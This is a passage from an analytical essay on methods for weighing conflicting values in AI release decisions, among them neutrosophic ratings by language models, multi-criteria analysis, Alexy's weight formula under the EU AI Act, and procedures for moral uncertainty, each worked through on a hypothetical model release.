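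Only limited release is admissible. The first community's support for general release cannot make up for the second community's opposition, which is the purpose of the rule. The rule works like maximin, with communities in place of probabilities. But limited release has no margin. Its value would fall to −0.03 if the second community's Ω were 1.1 instead of 1, and neither release would then be admissible. Nobody could measure a community's dislike of indeterminacy precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

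The rule reduces the three numbers to one and applies a cut-off, so it is still a binary threshold, though on a new scale. It also discards the distinction that motivated the three numbers. The value is 0 whether a community sees overwhelming reasons on both sides, (0.9, 0, 0.9), or hardly any reason on either side, (0.1, 0, 0.1). Both options pass, though the first involves about as much conflict as the scale allows. Under the proposal, the system would keep every community's ratings on record, so a person could still look up the difference, but it has no effect on the verdict.

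A requirement that every community approve becomes harder to meet as the number of communities grows. If each of 20 communities independently had a 95% chance of accepting limited release, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 36%. Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez concede that they have no principled way to divide people into communities, and that giving each community a single Ω may hide disagreement among its members.

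When no action is admissible, the system refers the choice to a person and reports which community blocks which option. Ternary Moral Logic, another proposal for AI systems, makes pausing and escalating a standard third verdict alongside proceeding and refusing. Despite the name, this verdict is an extra action and does not require a third truth value. It resembles the robot's question in Derner's scheme, but a designer still has to decide when the benefit of pausing outweighs the loss. In the release case, pausing means delay, which scores 44 points lower than limited release at the best estimate. The people who receive the escalated case must then choose by some other method.

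### Evidence from language models

The empirical support for the neutrosophic programme comes from asking language models to rate statements. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had each of four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) rate five statements five times, for 100 ratings in total. They told the models that *T*, *I* and *F* need not add up to 1. In 66 ratings the sum was above 1, which they call "hyper-truth".

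| Statement | Share of ratings with *T* + *I* + *F* above 1 | Average *T* + *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to save an innocent life is both right and wrong | 95% | 1.08 |
| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 70% | 0.76 |
| A man 1.75 metres tall is tall | 60% | 0.80 |
| The number of stars is even | 55% | 0.44 |
| "This sentence is false" | 50% | 0.49 |

The ethical statement, that lying is both right and wrong, stands out on both measures. A high *T* for this statement means the model accepts the contradiction, not that it rates lying as right. The paradox had the lowest rate, although the study had predicted a very high one. Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez nevertheless later summarised the effect as selective for paradoxes and ethical contradictions.

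The overall rate of 66% is also weaker evidence than the study suggests. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache compare it with 50%, which they say is the share of all possible triplets whose sum exceeds 1. The correct share is five-sixths, or about 83%, because triplets that sum to 1 or less fill only a sixth of the unit cube. Random numbers would therefore have produced "hyper-truth" more often than the models did, so the comparison does not support the claim that the models lean towards reporting conflict.

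They accept that the ratings partly reflect the instructions, that repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence, and that five statements may not be representative of their types. They do not claim to have found a hidden state inside the models.

Mason (2026), an outside researcher, repeated the experiment in *From Scalars to Tensors* with new prompts and five models from Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. The sum exceeded 1 in 84% of ratings, so the result is not limited to OpenAI's models. Yet Mason found that the three numbers did not always preserve the differences they were supposed to. Mistral's model usually gave (0, 1, 0) to the paradox, to the number of stars and to tomorrow's rain. Models also disagreed about the paradox. Claude rated it (0.5, 1, 0.5) every time, DeepSeek (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and Llama (0, 1, 0).

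Mason then asked the models to list what they could not evaluate, why, and how much it mattered. Their descriptions for the paradox and the stars shared less than 10% of their vocabulary, even when the numbers were identical. For Mistral's model, the difficulty with the paradox was self-reference, and with the stars it was that nobody could count them. The models' average *I* fell from 0.74 to 0.03 when Mason gave them obvious truths such as "2 + 2 = 4", so they were not simply answering by rote.

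Mason then removed the neutrosophic format and asked three of the models to identify any difficulties in deciding whether each statement was true. All ten themes from the earlier answers appeared again in each model's answers, so the format was not needed to elicit them. Mason still favours combining the numbers with written explanations, but an assessor looking for the reasons behind a model's uncertainty could start by asking for them in plain language.

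Later work focused on *T* + *F*, the proposed measure of value conflict. Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez report that in several thousand ratings from six model families, totals above 1 were concentrated on ethical conflicts. But when three judge models scored the same responses, the share they flagged as conflicts varied about threefold. A company using one of these models to find contested decisions could therefore find about three times as many by switching to another. The researchers call their results preliminary and note that no panel of people has checked them. They also don't know how often the system would escalate a decision in practice, or what that would cost.

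*Is the Ladder Measurable?* (2026) ran a larger test, collecting 1,980 ratings of 110 items from six model families. *T* + *F* exceeded 1 in 22.3% of ratings of ethical conflicts and 4.6% of other ratings, and the rate was higher for ethical conflicts in all six models. This is evidence that the measure responds to something in the statements, but it would be a poor way to detect ethical conflicts. A warning triggered whenever *T* + *F* exceeded 1 would miss more than three-quarters of them, and if one question in ten involved an ethical conflict, only about 35% of the warnings would be correct.

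The test also could not clearly separate ethical conflicts from logical paradoxes, which differed by 10.7 percentage points (interval −6.0 to 27.2). The exact cut-off mattered because *T* + *F* was exactly 1 in a third of all ratings. None of the 176 ratings of control items had a total above 1, but counting totals of exactly 1 as conflict would have flagged 77.8% of them. Removing the instruction that the numbers need not add up to 1 barely changed the results, but removing the neutrosophic framing made the effect disappear.

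*Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) tries to avoid this dependence on what models are asked to report by using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into a distribution over words. Words such as "true" and "correct" count towards *T*, words such as "false" and "myth" towards *F*, and words such as "unclear" and "debated" towards *I*. The method then measures each total separately against neutral statements, so a high *T* does not force *F* down. This removes the influence of the requested answer format, but the scale depends on the word lists and the neutral statements. A different choice of either could move *T* + *F* across 1 without any change in the model.

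## Weighing several criteria or rights

An assessor can also handle conflicting values without a new logic by using multi-criteria decision analysis, which means scoring each option on every relevant criterion and then combining or comparing the scores. The methods differ mainly in how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Judges face a similar problem when two rights conflict, and legal scholars have applied one formula for balancing rights to the EU's AI Act.

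### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It has the same form as additive multi-attribute utility, but people often choose the weights without thinking about trade-offs.

Suppose the company in the release case gives equal weight to two criteria, benefit and safety, and *p* is 0.08. The safety score runs from 0 for the option with the most expected harm to 100 for an option with none.

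| Option | Benefit score | Expected harm | Safety score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| Limited release | 60 | 16 | 80 | 70 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Limited release wins, and it would still win with any weight on safety between a third and three-quarters.

In a weighted sum, enough benefit can make up for any loss of safety, at a constant rate. Equal weights also set that rate. They make the full 80-point range of harm exactly as important as the full 100-point range of benefit, so each point of harm counts as much as 1.25 points of benefit (*w* = 1.25).

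The totals also depend on how the assessor divides the criteria. Suppose the company replaces safety with separate criteria for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and gives all three criteria equal weight. Safety then has two-thirds of the total weight. If each option keeps its old safety score on both new criteria, the total for delay rises to 67 and the total for general release falls to 33, without any new information about either option.

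### Rank reversal

Now suppose someone proposes publishing the model's weights. This would bring the same 100 points of benefit as general release but five times the expected harm, at 400 points, so nobody should choose it. But the safety scale now has to run from 400 points of harm to none.

| Option | Benefit score | Safety score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Limited release | 60 | 96 | 78 |
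| Delay | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Open weights | 100 | 0 | 50 |

General release now beats limited release by 90 to 78, although neither option has changed. Decision analysts call this rank reversal. With equal weights on the longer scale, 400 points of harm count as much as 100 points of benefit, so *w* has dropped from 1.25 to 0.25. A manager who wanted general release could make it outscore limited release by adding a reckless option to the list.

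The company can fix this by asking for the weights again whenever the range changes. It should ask how much cutting harm from 400 points to zero matters compared with raising benefit from zero to 100 points. Someone who thought 80 points of harm mattered as much as 100 points of benefit should answer "five times as much". That answer gives safety five-sixths of the weight. Limited release then scores 90, general release and delay 83 each, and open weights 17, which restores the original order.

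This works only if people adjust their answers enough, and in experiments they usually don't. If the company moved the weight on safety only halfway, from one-half to two-thirds, general release would still score higher, 87 to 84. It is safer to fix the ends of each scale before anyone lists the options, or to state *w* directly.

### Outranking

Outranking methods compare options in pairs and can leave a pair unranked. Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE, in France in the 1960s. In a simple version, one option outranks another if it passes two tests:

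- **Concordance:** the criteria on which it is at least as good have enough of the total weight.
- **Discordance:** it is not worse on any criterion by more than a set limit.

Suppose the company adds a third criterion, how easily it could withdraw the model. General release scores 50 on this criterion, and limited release and delay each score 100. Benefit has 45% of the weight, safety 35% and ease of withdrawal 20%. An option needs more than half the weight to pass the concordance test, and it fails the discordance test if it is more than 50 points worse on any criterion.

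Limited release outranks general release because it is at least as good on safety and ease of withdrawal, which have 55% of the weight, and only 40 points worse on benefit. It also outranks delay because it is at least as good on criteria with 65% of the weight and only 20 points worse on safety. Delay is at least as good as either release on criteria with 55% of the weight, but it is too far behind on benefit to outrank them. General release leads only on benefit, so it outranks neither alternative. This leaves general release and delay unranked against each other, but the company doesn't need to rank them because limited release outranks both.

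The weights here work like votes, so the company never has to say how much benefit makes up for a point of harm. It does have to choose the limits, and with a limit of 30 points instead of 50, limited release would no longer outrank general release. Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. With three equally weighted criteria, A can beat B on two of them, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two.

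PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, also accounts for the size of each gap. Suppose the preference for one option on a criterion rises steadily from 0 for a tie to 1 for a gap of 50 points or more. General release beats limited release by 40 points on benefit, which has a weight of 0.45, so its strength against limited release is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. For each option, the method then averages its strength against its rivals and, separately, their strength against it.

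| Option | Average strength against rivals | Rivals' average strength against it |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 0.405 | 0.55 |
| Limited release | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Delay | 0.345 | 0.45 |

One option ranks above another if it does better on both averages. Limited release ranks above both general release and delay. General release is stronger against its rivals than delay is, but its rivals are also stronger against it than delay's are against delay, so neither ranks above the other.

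A second version of PROMETHEE subtracts one average from the other and always gives a complete ranking. Delay then ranks just above general release, with a score of −0.105 against −0.145. This version is also open to rank reversal. If the company adds the open-weights option, scores it 0 for ease of withdrawal, and keeps the old units for safety, general release moves above delay, with a score of 0.09 against −0.04, because it is now also compared with a weak option that it outperforms.

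### Strict priority and vetoes

Some people reject trade-offs between certain criteria. A strict priority rule ranks options by the most important criterion and uses the others only to break ties. If safety comes first, the company must delay at any *p* above zero.

The company could soften the rule by treating differences of less than 20 points of harm as ties. Delay and limited release, with 0 and 16 points of harm, would then tie on safety, and limited release would win on benefit. But this tolerance can also produce a circular ranking. If three options have 0, 15 and 30 points of harm and 0, 10 and 20 points of benefit, the second beats the first on benefit, the third beats the second on benefit, and the first beats the third on safety.

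A veto rule discards every option that breaks a limit and then chooses among the rest on other grounds. With the earlier limit of 50 points of expected harm, the rule discards general release and then chooses limited release over delay because it brings more benefit, which the limit alone did not measure. But the rule still discards an option with 51 points of expected harm, however much benefit it would bring.

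### Proportionality and the weight formula

People often think of rights as vetoes, but courts allow limits on most rights if the limits are proportionate. The legal theorist Robert Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, divides this requirement into three tests and illustrates them with cases from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court:

- **Suitability:** a measure must help to achieve its aim. The court struck down a rule that made people pass a shooting test to get a falconry licence.
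- **Necessity:** no equally effective measure may be less intrusive. The court rejected a ban on puffed-rice sweets that buyers could mistake for chocolate, because a label would have protected buyers equally well.
- **Proportionality in the narrow sense:** the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

The suitability and necessity tests require no exchange rate because they only reject measures that do avoidable damage. Like Pareto optimisation, they would rule out open weights but none of the company's three original options.

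For the remaining cases, Alexy proposes the weight formula. Suppose a measure interferes with principle *i* in order to protect principle *j*. The weight of *i* in that case is

(*I*ᵢ × *A*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ) / (*I*ⱼ × *A*ⱼ × *R*ⱼ)

*I*ᵢ is how seriously the measure interferes with *i*, and *I*ⱼ is how seriously *j* would suffer without the measure. *A* is the abstract importance of each principle, and *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Interference counts as 1 if it is light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious, and abstract importance can use the same scale. Reliability is usually 1 for a well-established assumption, ½ for a plausible one and ¼ for one that is merely not evidently false. The measure is disproportionate if the result is above 1 and justified if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, the state may choose either way.

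Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, discusses a German court's order that the satirical magazine *Titanic* pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic reserve officer it had called a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". The Constitutional Court considered damages a serious interference with free expression because they could make the magazine's staff less willing to carry on as before. It thought the first insult did moderate harm at most, since the magazine had given several people similar joke descriptions. With equal abstract weights and reliable facts, Alexy's formula gives 4/2 = 2, so damages for that insult were disproportionate. The court considered the second insult humiliating and therefore serious, which gives 4/4 = 1, a tie, and it let the lower court's decision on that insult stand.

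The reliability terms matter more for AI. Suppose a regulator wants to ban the general release of a model. The ban would certainly interfere with research and business, to a moderate degree. Without it, the threat to public safety would be serious, but the evidence for this is only plausible. If the abstract weights are equal, the formula gives

(2 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 1

The regulator may therefore ban the release or allow it. If better evidence raised the reliability of the threat to 1, the result would be ½ and the ban would be justified. If the reliability fell to ¼, the result would be 2 and the ban would be disproportionate.

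Reliability resembles a probability here, but its scale is too coarse for unlikely disasters. The lowest value is ¼, so someone who used it in place of *p* would treat an 8% danger as at least 25% likely. The interference scale, by contrast, understates large harms. A serious interference can count for only four times as much as a light one, whereas general release of a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as good. Alexy allows scales with more levels but warns against too many.

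### Whether the numbers only dress up a judgement

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that no rational standards exist for this kind of weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or follow habit. The jurist Bernhard Schlink thought it was ultimately subjective. Alexy replies that the formula shows which claims a court has to defend with reasons, because each number stands for a claim such as "the interference with free expression is serious".

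This defends the judgements well, but it doesn't justify the arithmetic. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* points out that multiplying and dividing make sense only on a ratio scale, where one value can be twice as important as another. It expresses doubt that anyone can establish such a scale for constitutional values.

The tie over the AI ban depends on the numbers assigned to the three levels. Alexy uses 1, 2 and 4 so that the protection of a right grows faster as the interference becomes more serious. If the levels were 1, 2 and 3 instead, the same judgements would give 2 / (3 × ½) = 1.33, and the ban would be disproportionate. In the *Titanic* case, both scales give the same verdicts because the other terms cancel and only the order of the two ratings matters. The formula is therefore most reliable where it adds least to the judgement that one interference is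 more serious than the other. An assessor who uses it for anything more complicated should check whether a different set of numbers changes the answer.

Orwat and colleagues observe that legislators often write laws on rights for judges, who decide particular cases after the event. Such laws are hard to turn into general standards for assessing a product's risks beforehand.

### Proportionality under the AI Act

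The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the harms it covers include violations of fundamental rights. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that this definition is compatible with protecting rights if the Act is a balancing exercise in which lawmakers first weigh a system's potential harm against its purpose, then weigh how much regulation would reduce the risk against the burden on companies and authorities. For example, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons.

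Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies putting severity first, but they find that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk. Because providers partly classify their own systems, they may engage in "risk hacking", choosing a method that puts their product in a lower-risk category.

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for checking whether a system is in the right risk category. It is based on a draft of the Act with four categories: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The method uses a version of Alexy's formula without the reliability terms. The top of the fraction measures how much the category's restrictions interfere with the value that the system serves, and the bottom measures the importance of the value that the system endangers. Interference counts as 16 for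 the unacceptable category, which means a ban, 4 for high, 2 for limited and 1 for minimal. The importance of the endangered value is scored with the same four numbers.

The category is appropriate if the result is between 1 and 4. A result below 1 means the restrictions are too soft, and a result above 4 means they are too strict. Restrictions can therefore cost up to four times what they protect. This follows a principle in British safety law that companies should keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

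Their example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which the draft banned. The system serves public safety and endangers the principle of criminal culpability, and both have an abstract weight of 4. The importance of protecting culpability is also 4, so the result for a ban is

(16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4

This is just within the range, so Novelli and colleagues conclude that the category is appropriate. But the high-risk category, which would allow the software under strict conditions, gives (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1, also within the range. The test rules out the two lightest categories but doesn't show whether to regulate the software or ban it. Novelli and colleagues blur the difference by describing the 16 as the interference of the high-risk category. If one of the ratings for culpability were 2 instead of 4, the result for a ban would be 8, and the ban would fail the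 test.

Novelli and colleagues deal with uncertainty earlier, when they use a grid of likelihood and severity to assign each system an initial category. The grid puts even a major harm in the limited category if its likelihood is below 20%, so a model with an 8% chance of causing a disaster would get the same rating as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. This may be tolerable for courtroom software, but not for the risks in the release case.

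They accept that nobody can set compulsory numerical values for fundamental rights. Under their proposal, the European Commission might set the abstract weights, and national authorities would assess particular cases.

### Conclusions that new facts can defeat

Circumstances may change after an assessor has balanced the rights. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, therefore treat rights as default rules with exceptions. Defeasible reasoning allows new information to overturn a conclusion, which a new premise can never do in ordinary logic.

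Suppose the police want to use facial recognition in public places. By default they may not, because it would intrude on people's privacy. They can overcome that default by showing that the system reduces crime, that nothing less intrusive would work, and that there are safeguards against bias. If data later show that the system is biased against a minority, the justification no longer holds, and the police must change the system or stop using it.

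Ferrigno and colleagues also rank the rights in each situation. The assessor adopts the highest-ranked right that the system does not damage. In one example, a developer responds to a lethal pandemic by training a system on patients' records without their consent. Privacy ranks above public health, but the system damages privacy, so the assessor adopts public health. On its own, this rule would be perverse, because a right would lose its priority whenever a system damaged it.

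A later step corrects for this with a score. Each right is worth the number of rights on the list divided by its position, so privacy is worth 2 and public health 1. The assessor adds the values of the adopted rights and subtracts those of the damaged ones, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. If public health ranked first, the score would be 2 − 1 = 1. The result therefore depends on the ranking, which a person still has to supply. The score is a weighted sum whose weights come from positions on the list instead of from anyone's view of how much each right matters.

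The more useful part of the proposal is the list of facts that would overturn a decision, such as users getting past the filters on biological advice. These facts work like the signposts in Robust Decision Making, and outsiders can check them more easily than a change in the company's estimate of *p*. However, the list leaves out any evidence too weak to trigger an exception. Ferrigno and colleagues leave a complete formal model to future work, so nobody yet knows how well the approach would work on a real system.

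### Combining unlike AI risks

A general-purpose model can pose many risks at once, such as financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from biological weapons, loss of public trust and violations of privacy. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to reach an overall verdict. Citing Schmitz and colleagues (2025), they describe a weighted sum as a relatively simple way to combine risks, with weights that can depend on how people will use the system. But a general-purpose model has many uses, and some of its risks are much easier to measure than others.

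Existing schemes for assessing AI combine ratings in different ways. The VCIO scheme, which rates how trustworthy a system is, averages its scores. The German Data Ethics Commission's "criticality pyramid" and a human-rights framework from the Alan Turing Institute use the highest level of risk instead. The choice of rule can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example with risks scored from 0 to 10.

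| Model | Biological | Cyber | Privacy | Manipulation | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Model A is safer on average, but it has by far the worst single risk. Judging each model only by its highest score captures that risk but ignores the other scores, so a model that scored 10 on all four risks would look no worse than A.

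*AURA* (2025), a framework for AI agents, keeps the weighted sum but also measures how unevenly the risk is spread. With equal weights, the variance is 12 for A and 0 for B, so the assessor can see that A has a serious problem despite its low average. This helps an assessor decide where to add safeguards, but it doesn't determine whether to release the model.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for the AI Act's code of practice that lets users choose between average and worst-case scoring. Worst-case mode takes the model's lowest safety score on each test item but then averages those scores across a group of items, so a model that scores 100 on nine items and 0 on the tenth still gets 90.

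The tool can also combine the safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, using a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, this is the square root of *s* × (100 − *c*). A safety score of 0 then gives a total of 0 whatever the capability, so a good result on one measure cannot fully make up for a terrible result on the other. But a capable, well-behaved model with *s* = 90 and *c* = 60 gets the same total, 60, as a weak, badly behaved one with *s* = 40 and *c* = 10, even though the two need different safeguards.

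Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. An established principle in risk management, "globally at least equivalent", suggests that it need not, since it allows one risk to increase if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. This is reasonable when the risks are of the same kind and fall on the same people, as when an engineer adds weight to one part of an aircraft to make another part safer. It is harder to defend when better privacy for a model's users is supposed to offset a greater danger of a pandemic among people who never use it.

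The answer also depends on what "unacceptable" means. If the assessor has already weighed the risk against the model's benefits and the alternatives, calling it unacceptable settles the matter. If the risk has only exceeded a limit set without considering these, the assessor still has to compare the options. Delay may have its own risks, for example if the model would have helped defenders find security flaws. If every option exceeds some limit, a veto rule eliminates them all and leaves the company with no guidance.

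Separate limits can also be too lenient, because a model could fall just under each of ten limits and still be too dangerous overall. Where risks share a unit, such as expected deaths, a limit on the total can prevent this, as it does for US rocket launches. Privacy and public trust have no such unit, so the company would need separate limits or an explicit trade-off for them.

A single unacceptable risk is a good reason to rule out a particular form of release, but not necessarily every release of the model, because a more limited release may keep that risk at an acceptable level.

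## Combining different moral views

Weighing rights or limiting harm requires a moral view, and an assessor may not be sure which view is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do, but not how to weigh future people's interests against those of people alive now. Philosophers have proposed several procedures for acting under this uncertainty, some of which treat a person's competing moral theories like members of a group that must make a decision.

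### One unsure person or several who disagree

Suppose two moral views bear on the release case. On the first, the company should bring people as much benefit as it can. On the second, it must not expose strangers to serious danger without their consent. These scores rate each option on each view and already account for the facts about the model, including *p*.

| Option | First view | Second view |
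|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | 0 |
| Limited release | 60 | 80 |
| Delay | 0 | 100 |

A single director might have a credence of 0.6 in one moral view and 0.4 in another, or 60% of the public might be sure of the first view and 40% sure of the second. The arithmetic can be the same, but the numbers measure different things. A director should change a credence in response to a good argument, while the public's shares change only if people change their minds. People can also refuse a deal, lie about what they want, or object that nobody asked them. A procedure that suits one unsure director may therefore be unfair or unworkable for a divided public.

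### Following the favourite theory

The simplest procedure is to act on the theory one thinks most likely to be right. The director then chooses general release, which is the best option on the first view, and does not have to compare one theory with another.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how a person counts theories. Someone might have a credence of 0.1 in egoism and 0.9 in utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible. If the 0.9 were spread evenly over ten versions of utilitarianism, that person would have to act as an egoist. Likewise, if the director's first view were split into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, the second view would become the favourite and the company would delay.

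A variant avoids this by choosing the option most likely to be right. The probabilities of the two versions are then added together, and general release wins with 0.6. But neither procedure considers how much is at stake. Both would pick general release even if limited release scored 99 on the first view, just one point less than general release. They also can't pick a compromise that isn't the best option on any view.

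### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is right. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, a person multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by their credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default procedure because expected utility theory is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and they think moral uncertainty should be treated the same way when the theories allow it.

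| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | The same, with the second view's scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 60 | 60 |
| Limited release | 68 | 356 |
| Delay | 40 | 400 |

The director should choose limited release under the original scores, but delay if the second view's scores are multiplied by ten. General release is best if the multiplier is below 0.75, limited release if it is between 0.75 and 4.5, and delay if it is above 4.5.

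The second view does not determine the multiplier, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Someone certain of that view would make the same choices whether its scores were 0, 80 and 100 or 0, 800 and 1,000. Asking about gambles would reveal the scale within each view, but not how the two scales compare.

The central difficulty for the procedure is that moral theories have no obvious common scale for measuring what is at stake. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) consider this perhaps the most important difference between moral and factual uncertainty. A gambler who does not know which number will come up can still measure every outcome in dollars. But utilitarians think it would be wrong not to kill one person to save fifty, while people who believe in strict rights think the killing would be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues find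 no intuitive answer to which of these theories has more at stake, and report that Derek Parfit called the problem "fatal".

Some moral theories may rank acts but have no scale for how much worse one act is than another. On Kant's theory, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to ask which difference is larger.

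### Working without a shared scale

MacAskill and colleagues respond by matching the procedure to the available information. When theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each alternative it beats under a theory, weighted by credence in that theory. General release then scores 1.2, limited release 1.0 and delay 0.8. Limited release loses because the rule doesn't account for how close it comes to the best option on the second view.

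The result also depends on how the company lists its options. Suppose it splits limited release into two versions, one slightly better than the other on both views. The better version now scores 2.0 and general release 1.8, so limited release wins.

When theories have scales that can't be compared with each other, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance. In the release case, this means multiplying the second view's scores by about 0.95, and limited release still ranks first.

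However, this method is open to rank reversal because the variance depends on which options are listed. Adding the option of publishing the model's weights, which scores −100 on the first view and −1,000 on the second, lowers the multiplier to about 0.16 and makes general release score highest. Before it adjusts the scores, the company can prevent this by removing any option that is worse than some alternative on every view.

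Even with a shared scale, a theory that a person thinks is almost certainly false can control the decision because its stakes are enormous, a problem known as fanaticism. If the director had a credence of 0.01 in the second view, but its scores were 1,000 times as large, the totals would be 99 for general release, 859 for limited release and 1,000 for delay. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe someone who is nearly sure that insects cannot suffer but devotes her life to them because there are about 10<sup>19</sup> of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not certain that she is making a mistake.

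### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates, a metaphor he considered roughly right. Newberry and Ord give the parliament more definite rules. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, then vote as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes.

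In the release case, the first view has 60 delegates and the second has 40. If all of them voted for their favourite option, general release would have a 60% chance and delay a 40% chance. This lottery is worth 60 on the first view and 40 on the second. Limited release is worth 60 on the first view and 80 on the second, so the second group would gain a lot from it and the first group nothing. The second group could therefore offer a deal in which 70 delegates vote for limited release and 30 for general release. The deal is worth 72 on the first view and 56 on the second, so both groups do better than under the lottery.

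The option with the most votes actually wins, which here is limited release. Any deal that divides the votes between general and limited release, and benefits both groups, gives limited release more than half the votes. The delegates must not know this rule when they negotiate, because the larger group could then outvote the smaller one. One person can assume that imaginary delegates don't know the rule, but real politicians would soon work it out.

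A theory gets no extra seats in the moral parliament for having high stakes, so the parliament resists fanaticism. The delegates also never have to compare the theories' scales of value. The drawback is that someone has to guess how an imaginary negotiation would end.

### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the negotiation with a formula from bargaining theory, based on work by the mathematician John Nash. A fallback represents what each side gets if there is no agreement. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are an option's scores on the two views, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the fallback's scores, the director should choose the option with the highest value of

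(*u*₁ − *d*₁)<sup>0.6</sup> × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)<sup>0.4</sup>

An option is ineligible if it is worse than the fallback on either view. With a fallback of zero on both views, limited release gets 60<sup>0.6</sup> × 80<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 67. The other two options each score 0 on one view, so their products are 0. Multiplying the second view's scores by 10 multiplies every product by 10<sup>0.4</sup>, which leaves the order unchanged. The director can therefore choose limited release without knowing how the scales compare.

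The difficulty in using the formula is choosing the fallback, because when one person is weighing several theories, there is no real state of disagreement to return to. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several candidates without settling on one. The table shows how the choice of fallback affects the result if the director may also use lotteries.

| Fallback | Its scores on the two views | Result |
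|---|---|---|
| The lowest score on each view | 0 and 0 | limited release |
| A lottery between the two favourites, weighted by credence | 60 and 40 | 70% chance of limited release, 30% of general release |
| Delay | 0 and 100 | delay |
| General release | 100 and 0 | general release |

If the company delays whenever its directors disagree, the second view already has its best outcome and no deal can improve on it. The lowest-score fallback has a weakness too, because the proposal to publish the weights would lower it to −100 and −1,000, and general release would win. Leaving out options that are worse than another option on every view again fixes this.

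Without lotteries, the zero fallback also gives the second view too much power. Even a credence of 0.01 in that view would rule out general release, because any product with a zero in it is zero. One community could block an option in the same way under the neutrosophic rule. If lotteries are allowed, the solution is a 97.5% chance of general release and a 2.5% chance of limited release, which is much closer to the director's credences.

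The formula has a separate problem with lotteries, because it uses only an option's average score on each view. A coin toss between general release and delay averages 50 on both views, so the formula ranks it equal to a small pilot that is certain to score 50 on both. But the toss is sure to produce the worst outcome according to one of the views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people drawn to compromise would be just as happy with a coin toss.

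The answer can also change when someone makes several decisions together. In another of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also choose between charities for extinction risk and for homeless people. She has equal credence in two moral views. The scores for the two views are:

| Donation | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
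| Homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each, which gives an average of 0 on both views. If she bargains over them together, she should let two die and donate to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. She then follows each view on the choice where it assigns higher stakes. A company that decides on a release separately from its safety budget could miss such a deal. The moral parliament has the same problem, and nobody can negotiate over every future decision at once.

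In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness that adjusts the moral theories' scales. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether this or the bargaining approach is better.

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining between moral theories. They start from the practice of dividing donations in proportion to one's credence in each theory, which they say guides billions of dollars of giving. But this can be wasteful. Suppose Jane is torn between a view on which more births are good and one on which they are bad. If she gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. On both views, funding malaria nets is better than achieving nothing, so bargainers for the two views would agree to fund nets.

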